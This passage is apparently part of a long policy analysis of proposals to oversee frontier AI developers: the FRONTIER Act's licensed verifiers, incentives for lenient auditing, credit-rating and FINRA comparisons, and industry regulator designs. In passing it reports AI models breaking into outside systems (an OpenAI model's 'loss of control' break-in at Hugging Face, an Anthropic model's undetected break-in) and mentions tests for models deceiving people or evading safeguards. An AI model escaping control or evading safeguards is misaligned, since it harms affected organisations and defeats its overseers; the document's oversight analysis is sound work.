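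| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

A company must pass both financial thresholds to reach a tier. A laboratory that spent $30 billion on research but sold very little would not need a verifier. According to Trahan's office (2026), every large developer would have needed one under the June draft. The change spares smaller companies an expensive review, but it ties oversight to sales, which are a poor guide to what a model can do.

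### Licences and inspections

A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could approve the plan only if every part was adequate, and could set up expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences.

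The bill's section on verification contains little about money. Developers choose their verifiers and presumably pay them. The bill has the same rules on financial interests and fees for yearly compliance audits as the Illinois law, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the under secretary. It doesn't limit how soon a verifier that has criticised a developer can be replaced by that developer.

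Verifiers would have much better access than most reviewers have today. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems when asked, and could impose only narrow security restrictions. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limits on what the verifier saw.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the developer's own engineers used. It would report at least every six months, and within a week if new information overturned an earlier conclusion. The under secretary would get each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't quietly negotiate changes to the final version first. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days, and the under secretary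 could review redactions that other officials thought too broad.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. This would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI limited the scope of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, "loss of control" of a model is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of recognising it. A verifier could then have asked for the June alarm records, and OpenAI could have been fined for withholding them.

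The standard verifiers would apply is less impressive. It treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would probably bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though most people would find a 1% chance of such a disaster frightening. The calculation also lets benefits to customers and shareholders offset harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Two honest verifiers could give enormously different estimates of the probability of disaster, so a developer could look for one whose estimate is low.

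The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Existing very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with spare capacity received its licence. Even if Congress had passed the bill in January 2027 and officials had met every deadline, the requirement would not have taken effect until well into 2028.

### What happens after a bad report

If a verifier found a serious weakness, it would recommend fixes. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to send the verifier's opinion to the under secretary.

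The developer could still decline to make the fixes. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it doesn't list rejecting a verifier's advice as an offence. The under secretary could respond by tightening the minimum requirements for all safety frameworks, but rewriting a regulation takes months.

The government's main tool is an emergency order. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and could take effect without warning if there was no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day, and wilful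 violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are strong powers, but they apply only when a catastrophe is close. The bill defines a catastrophe much as the Illinois law does. A company with weak security and careless monitoring might be dangerous for years without ever triggering these powers. Even Fathom, which welcomed the bill, asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

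The emergency power would also replace other federal powers to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could do so through a different procedure unless another law expressly allowed it. Developers would know which procedure to expect, but a hesitant commerce secretary could delay urgent restrictions.

### Who could be sued

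Unlike the early versions of SB 813, the July bill protects verifiers rather than developers from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and not for other losses such as a ruined business. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected.

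The argument for this immunity is reasonable. A small organisation that had to pay for a billion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt, and probably few would enter the market on those terms. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful. A financial auditor who approves false accounts has to worry about being sued by investors, whereas a licensed verifier would have to worry mostly about its reputation and its licence. Verifiers' caution would therefore depend largely on how often the government revokes licences.

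### The revised bill and its rivals

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such requirements. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objected to blocking state requirements and also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

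Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally signed on as of early December, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

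Two rival proposals appeared at about the same time. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies.

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Anthropic told The Next Web that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

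| Proposal | Who examines the developer | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed verifiers chosen by the developer | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | Blocked on several subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Order blocking a dangerous model | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refusing the approval that each advanced model needs before release | Allowed |
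| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Order blocking an unacceptably dangerous release | Allowed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a licence | Proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Some blocked |

The biggest practical difference is that the MONITOR Act would make a developer wait for the government to approve its model, as an aircraft manufacturer does, while the FRONTIER Act would let it go ahead unless the government intervened. Anthropic's draft would have made intervention slower still, because officials would first have had to persuade a judge. Hashim argues that the draft might even have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

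Approval before release leaves a gap if engineers can use the model internally in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly, since evaluators would test models before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

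The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, which might have given Hugging Face a much simpler claim against OpenAI. The July FRONTIER Act instead leaves claims against developers to existing law.

With government evaluators, verifiers wouldn't compete for a developer's business, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to begin, although emergency orders would be available almost at once. The bill has one Republican backer but may still not pass. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

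### A strict verifier and a lenient one

Competition among verifiers could lead them to lower their standards. Suppose a developer is choosing between two licensed verifiers that each charge $15 million a year. The stricter one would want another month of tests before a release, which would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, while the other would accept the tests already done.

The developer saves $100 million by choosing the lenient verifier. The strict verifier couldn't win the contract even by working for free, because that would save the developer only $15 million. It would win only if its approval were worth at least $100 million more to the developer than the lenient verifier's, perhaps because insurers offered a large discount or important customers insisted on it.

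The strict verifier might therefore be tempted to relax. Suppose the contract would bring it $10 million in profit, and its licence is worth $60 million in future profits from other clients. Leniency stops paying when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that leniency costs the firm its licence, *L* is what the licence is worth, and *G* is the profit it gains by being lenient. The expected loss has to exceed $10 million, so with a $60 million licence the chance of losing it must be more than one in six. If the chance is lower, the licence must be worth more:

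| Chance of losing the licence | Licence must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | $500 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 20% | $50 million |

If the government revoked licences only after a catastrophe, a verifier's chance of losing its licence might well be 2% or less. Few small specialist firms have a licence worth $500 million, so the threat would not deter most of them. A firm that expected to leave the business soon would have even less to lose.

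Officials can't keep verifiers strict just by threatening to punish bad ones harshly, because a licence is valuable to an honest firm only if honest firms get work. If all the leading developers preferred lenient verifiers, a strict firm would keep its licence but have no clients.

The government could raise the chance of detection by checking the verifiers' work directly. The July bill lets the under secretary order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If a second verifier repeated a quarter of all reviews and noticed excessive leniency 80% of the time, a lenient verifier would have a 20% chance of being exposed. If an exposed verifier always lost its licence, the $60 million licence would then be worth protecting. But the second verifier would need to be independent of both the first and the developer, which might be its next client.

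### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, had many of the same incentives. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) formally recognised certain agencies, and many regulated investors needed recognised ratings for the bonds they bought. This gave private firms a semi-official role and guaranteed demand for their ratings, as the FRONTIER Act would for verifiers.

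Investors originally paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. S&P's ratings rose to match after it began charging issuers too.

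The consequences were much worse for mortgage securities, which banks made by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. A few banks created most of these securities and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too demanding. In 2004 an S&P employee complained in an email that the firm had lost a large deal to Moody's because S&P had wanted much more protection against losses.

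According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

Competition wasn't the only cause. The agencies' models relied on data from a period without a national fall in house prices, so analysts under no commercial pressure might have made many of the same mistakes. But *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found a similar pattern in ordinary corporate bonds, which were simpler to judge. As a third agency, Fitch, gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

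The punishment was slow and mild. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states over its pre-crisis ratings. The same year, it accepted a one-year ban from rating one type of commercial mortgage security because of more recent conduct. None of the three big agencies lost its official recognition over the crisis, and they still dominate the market. Removing one would have been very disruptive. A government that had licensed only three AI verifiers might also hesitate to remove one, because developers would need to find another.

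### What supporters of competition reply

Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act would hold competing verifiers to one public standard and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. The July bill goes further than the old rules for rating agencies. Officials would approve each verifier's methods in advance and revoke its licence if it departed from them seriously enough to impair its work. They would also have to revoke the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

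This exception is clever because it rewards a verifier for putting criticism in writing. A verifier that stayed silent to please a client would lose its best defence if something went wrong. Listing dozens of minor worries would not be enough, because the bill would protect a verifier only if it had identified the relevant failure and recommended a fix that would have worked.

Supporters also say that competition among verifiers improves their methods. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law because such standards would become outdated, as the slow revision of aviation standards suggests. Several verifiers trying different approaches would probably discover more than a single government office would, and one might find what another missed.

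Competition between rating agencies can even favour the stricter one. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips studied S&P's entry into the market for rating American insurers, which A.M. Best had long dominated. They found that S&P set a higher standard than Best for a similar rating. Stronger insurers sought S&P's rating anyway, because it distinguished them from weaker competitors.

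A safe AI developer might choose a strict verifier for the same reason, but its customers have less to gain from that choice. People buying insurance care a lot about whether the insurer will be able to pay them, so a better rating brings in business. A customer using a chatbot to write emails gains little personally if the developer reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Insurers or government buyers could supply some of the missing demand by requiring developers to use a strict verifier.

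A more dependable remedy is to let verifiers compete for licences but not for clients. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the under secretary could assign each one a verifier for a fixed term, along the lines of the Gujarat experiment and Anthropic's June 2026 proposals. Verifiers could still develop different methods, and officials could give more work to those whose findings held up in repeat tests. The July FRONTIER Act provides for neither shared funding nor assigned verifiers, but it requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are and what Congress should change.

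## Finance: an industry-funded regulator and the plan to copy it for AI

Nearly every American brokerage firm has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so brokers can't choose a lenient regulator the way AI developers might choose a lenient verifier. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them from the industry. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA is therefore a self-regulatory organization, with legal powers that the nuclear industry's institute has never had.

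In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US treasury secretary supported a similar body for frontier AI, but the administration's version had reportedly stalled by the end of August.

### How FINRA governs brokers

Congress gave stock exchanges a formal role in policing their members in 1934, and four years later it let other brokers form an association to do the same. FINRA took over that association's work in 2007. For decades a firm could refuse to join and have the SEC supervise it directly, but Congress ended that option in 1983, partly to save the SEC's resources.

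FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). That averages a little over $400,000 per firm, though large firms pay far more than small ones. A firm that resents an inspection can't stop paying its fees without giving up its business.

FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). The industry still has a strong voice on the board. Its chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage company Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

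FINRA's rules cover matters such as fraud, record-keeping, and how firms treat customers and supervise staff. To change a rule, FINRA submits the new text to the SEC, which invites public comments and usually decides within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC doesn't approve everything automatically. In April 2026, for example, it opened proceedings on whether to approve or reject changes to the rules on what firms may earn for selling new shares and bonds, according to FINRA's *SEC Requests Comment on Proposal to Facilitate Capital Formation* (2026).

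Members must hand over records and answer questions when FINRA asks, and FINRA can bar people who refuse. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, or make the firm repay customers. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA imposed its largest penalty in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. It found that Robinhood had given customers misleading information, suffered serious outages and let unsuitable customers trade options, which are risky bets on future prices. The fine was about 6% of the company's 2020 revenue.

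### The frauds it missed

Dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, the dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. On a purchase and later sale of 1,000 shares, the extra 12.5 cents would have cost an investor $125.

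In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor had failed in its duty to police those dealers, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement and give public members a majority on its board. The professors had found the pattern in ordinary price data, without special access. Outsiders have no comparable data on how AI companies train and use their models.

FINRA and its predecessor also missed two large frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates. Bernard Madoff's fraud cost investors about $17 billion. FINRA had no power over the investment advice business he used for the fraud, but it did inspect the brokerage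 firm he ran alongside that business.

The government's regulator, the SEC, did no better on Madoff. It received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years and never properly investigated. Having both a private and a public regulator didn't help, because neither checked whether the trades Madoff reported had taken place.

Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly made this complaint, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA. Bennett said FINRA's fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules properly.

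FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that bring securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct, but FINRA's total of zero is still surprisingly low.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. The researchers could work this out only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. FINRA is much more open in this respect than the nuclear institute, which keeps its grades secret.

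### The inspections that fees pay for

Unlike brokerage firms, investment advisers have no self-regulatory organization, so the SEC inspects them with its own staff. In 2010 it examined about 9% of them, which works out to one inspection per adviser about every 11 years. Around that time, the SEC and FINRA together examined roughly half of all brokerage firms each year.

This doesn't prove that the inspections were good, and Madoff's firm was inspected many times. But it supports the main practical argument for an industry-funded regulator, which is that Congress often won't pay for enough inspectors. If AI developers funded the regulator, it could hire more inspectors and offer salaries closer to those at the companies they inspect.

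### Three designs for AI

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. He argued that a developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to hurry. If the law made every leading developer join one body and follow its rules, none of them would fall behind the others by being careful.

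In Thomas's first design, the Frontier Model Forum would become the regulator, and each member company would get a seat on the board alongside independent directors. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, the developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the company released it anyway, the regulator could suspend the model, impose a fine, and in extreme cases bar the company from operating.

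Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, "frontier model" could mean a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, until experts developed a threshold based on what models can do.

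Before releasing a major new model, a company would declare to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check this every year. Once the FARO had developed its own technical standards, auditors could test compliance with those instead.

The audits Google proposes would be weak at first. Auditors would get "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as the cards companies publish to describe their models. An auditor who saw only those would not have learned of OpenAI's June alarm. The audited company could respond to the findings and plan its fixes before the report was final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, whereas the Illinois law requires companies to publish at least a redacted version. Google's concern about leaks is reasonable, but under its plan the public would have to rely on the FARO's judgment.

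Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants a standards body that tests the models themselves, working with federal agencies and national laboratories. The tests would cover serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and would check for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones of its own, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

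Thomas revised his design at the end of July. Member companies would now elect the industry's representatives, and independent directors would outnumber them by two or three. He also proposed much more oversight of development practices than Google or Hassabis did. Inspectors would examine how companies select data and train models, and even a model meant only for a company's own engineers would have to pass safety tests before use.

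| | Thomas, July version | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations, for now | The same starting point, then a test of ability | Those whose models reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry members | Independent and industry members | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members |
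| Funding | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Before release | The model must pass safety tests | The company declares that it followed its framework | Up to 30 days of testing, voluntary at first |
| Models used only inside the company | Must also pass tests | No separate approval | No separate approval |

Hassabis described his board in an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, where he said he wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among its members. Thomas thinks a board needs people with good judgment and experience of challenging powerful companies more than it needs famous scientists. He is probably right, since the staff would do the technical work and the board would have to decide what to do when a company objected.

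### Thirty days before release

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily share new models for "up to 30 days" before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of 2026.

The wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that handed over its model five days before release would still be taking part. Thirty days may be too short to investigate how an agent behaves over long tasks, particularly if testers find something strange. A review tied to release would also miss any earlier use inside the company.

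Hassabis doesn't say how anyone would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Developers would help design the early tests, and a company that didn't want a binding rule could keep arguing that the tests needed more work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Kahn's readers that there should be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing. A law could set a date after which testing became compulsory unless officials found a specific reason to wait.

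The 30-day period resembles one in an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

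That access comes earlier than Hassabis's review might, because companies often share a model with selected partners before releasing it to the public. But the order's tests cover only cyberattacks, and it expressly bars using the new process as a basis for compulsory licences. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

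Google wanted its regulator to work alongside this government testing. This division of labour is sensible because intelligence agencies know about threats that they can't discuss with a private body, while a private regulator could cover dangers outside national security and explain more of its work to the public.

The government has been very secretive about its process so far. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

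### Slowing down together

Hassabis's most ambitious idea, which he mentions in only part of a sentence, is that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

A slowdown is the clearest case of the competition problem Thomas describes. Suppose that pausing for a month would cost a developer $400 million if its rivals carried on, because customers would leave, but only $50 million if everyone paused. Suppose the developer also values the reduction in risk at $100 million. It would join a general pause but wouldn't pause alone. If every developer is in the same position, nobody pauses, although all would prefer that everyone did.

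Competitors who agreed among themselves to delay their products could break antitrust law. Congress can protect a self-regulatory organization from that risk, as it has in finance, and the government agency supervising the organization could check that the companies weren't using safety as an excuse to keep prices high or new rivals out.

The essay doesn't explain who would order a slowdown, what would trigger it or how anyone would know that companies had obeyed. Inspectors would need to see how much computing power each company was using for training and what its internal models were doing. A review of finished models would show them neither. Developers outside the United States could also keep developing models during a slowdown. In the week the essay appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems.

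### The draft order that stalled

The administration had its own reasons to consider a new regulator. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the measures excessive. The government had no established rules for such decisions, so the companies had to negotiate with officials case by case.

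Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It wasn't clear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would supervise it.

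Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 28 August, Hess (2026) also reported the stall in *US still pinning down AI approach* and wrote that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

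The administration had announced no such order by early December. It had instead persuaded six companies to sign the White House accord in September, and the main AI bills in Congress relied on private verifiers or government evaluators. The new body would almost certainly not be running by the end of the year, as Hassabis had hoped it would be.

An executive order could not have created a true equivalent of FINRA, because only Congress could require developers to join and give the body's rules the force of law. Thomas suggests that the president could still use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement and protect its members from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards.

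The accord achieves a little of this, but the companies will write its minimum standards themselves. Nobody has the job of approving those standards before they take effect, as the SEC would have to do for similar rules in finance.

### A handful of members instead of 3,000

FINRA can punish almost any of its members with little effect on the stock market or its own budget. An AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen members. Suppose it employed 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, Thomas's rough estimate of what good ones cost. If five leading developers split the $200 million bill equally, each would pay $40 million. A company with $5 billion in revenue could easily afford that, but the regulator would find it hard to lose a fifth of its income. Officials would also hesitate to suspend a company's best model, because doing so could disrupt many businesses that relied on it.

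Member companies might also learn to go easy on one another because there would be so few of them. An industry representative who votes for a harsh penalty this year knows that her own company could be next. Thomas expects the opposite, because rivals would enjoy seeing each other under scrutiny, and a rule that is expensive for one company may be cheap for another. Both could happen, since companies would probably support strict enforcement of rules that mainly hurt a competitor and weaker enforcement against bad practices they all shared.

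Thomas argues that a Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, while the public and the government would be watching every frontier developer closely. Having fewer companies to oversee does help, because it would be easier to station inspectors permanently at five companies than at 3,000. But Madoff's firm was well known and had been inspected many times. The harder task is noticing a problem inside a company that everyone is already watching. Anthropic itself took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models.

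Thomas also thinks incumbents would gain little by writing rules that keep newcomers out, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This argument is fairly convincing for rules that add paperwork and testing costs, but less so for rules that favour one technical approach or restrict open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board, which would help make such rules less likely.

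### Tests that might miss the danger

A FINRA inspector can check a broker's records to see whether a customer's money is where it should be, but an AI inspector has no equally reliable way to check whether a model is safe. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, that benchmarks stop being useful as models improve, that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate may soon be out of date because the model keeps changing.

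Suppose an inspector asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still produce that result in about one of every 13 such tests, and criminals who used it to try the task 1,000 times would succeed about 50 times. The inspector could run more attempts, but a long task may take a model days and cost a lot of money. She also cannot be sure that she has chosen the right task.

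Nguyen and her colleagues therefore want the regulator to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and to admit that its early judgments are provisional. This would suit oversight of development practices, because an inspector can check those even if she doesn't know whether a model is safe. She can find out whether staff investigate alarms, whether they test a model before giving it access to company systems, and whether anyone changed a test after seeing a bad result. But companies might learn to run processes that impress inspectors even when nobody understands the model.

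FINRA's way of changing rules would be useful for AI because a regulator could replace an obsolete test immediately, without the long wait for a new edition that slows changes to aviation's software standard. More important changes would require a few months of public comment, which is a long time in AI but much faster than most legislation.

### Who would supervise the regulator

The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organizations since 1934. It knows how brokers make money, and it can overrule FINRA or punish a firm directly. No agency has similar experience with AI developers.

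The administration's plan gave the job to the SEC. The SEC has the right legal experience, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. Other agencies also supervise bodies of this kind, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the organisation that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid.

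Thomas would build the new supervisor around the Commerce Department's CAISI, which has relevant expertise. But Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Finding people who understand frontier models will be difficult if a past job at a frontier company disqualifies them.

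A private board might also keep the rules steadier from one administration to the next, because its directors would be harder to remove than the leaders of independent agencies. According to Thomas, the president can now dismiss those leaders at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But a private regulator's distance from government worries some lawyers, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

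The supervisor would need the power to act when the private body didn't. The energy commission can order the grid organisation to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences for a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas would combine these powers, letting the AI supervisor set a deadline for a new rule and write its own if the private body missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. The supervisor could also punish developers directly. The companies would then have a good reason to write serious rules, since they might like the government's version less.

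### Limiting the companies' influence

Many of the people who would have to follow the new rules liked Hassabis's proposal. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk described it as a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Among the heads of the leading developers, the main exception was Amodei, who wants a government agency with the power to block models. The supporters may have liked the proposal because it is sensible, or because they expected a regulator they would find acceptable. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, thought the proposal self-serving.

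Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before the financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA, because a broker can't take its fees to another regulator as a bank could take its business to another rating agency. A single compulsory body doesn't have to please companies to keep their fees, but its staff and directors can still gradually come to see things as the industry does. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

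Thomas proposes making the independent directors hard for either side to control. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A candidate for the board would need support from most of its industry members and most of its independent members. The supervisor could veto candidates but not choose them.

This would let the independent directors keep out people they considered too close to the industry, but it would also let the industry keep out its critics. On a board with five industry members, three could block any candidate. Thomas wants directors whom the companies respect, but some of the best overseers may be people the companies dislike. It would be safer to require industry support for only a few of the independent seats.

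A public majority isn't necessarily permanent, either. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of FINRA's board seats. If that is correct, FINRA wants to undo a safeguard it acquired after the Nasdaq scandal. Congress could prevent this at an AI regulator by requiring a public majority by law.

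The two sets of remedies differ sharply on funding. Thomas would charge providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would supply a large share of the budget. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge. Nguyen and her colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but they want "neutral, non-industry money" to pay for defining what counts as safe. Separate public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations.

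The stricter rule is attractive, but its proponents don't say where the money would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but its reluctance to pay for inspectors is one reason to consider an industry-funded body. Philanthropists could help, though some of the most likely donors own shares in AI companies. Thomas's levy seems good enough if it is compulsory and the companies can't reduce it, because money gives a company influence mainly when the company can threaten to stop paying.

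Companies can also threaten to withhold access. Nguyen and her colleagues would have a single agreement cover both multi-year funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. This access would make the regulator a prime target for spies, since it could see unreleased models from every leading developer. It could reduce the danger by testing models on the companies' premises and never holding copies of the weights.

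## The European Union's scientific panel for AI models

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a Scientific Panel of outside experts can formally warn officials, who normally have two weeks to decide whether to act, about a dangerous model. The panel can't order a company to do anything. That power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

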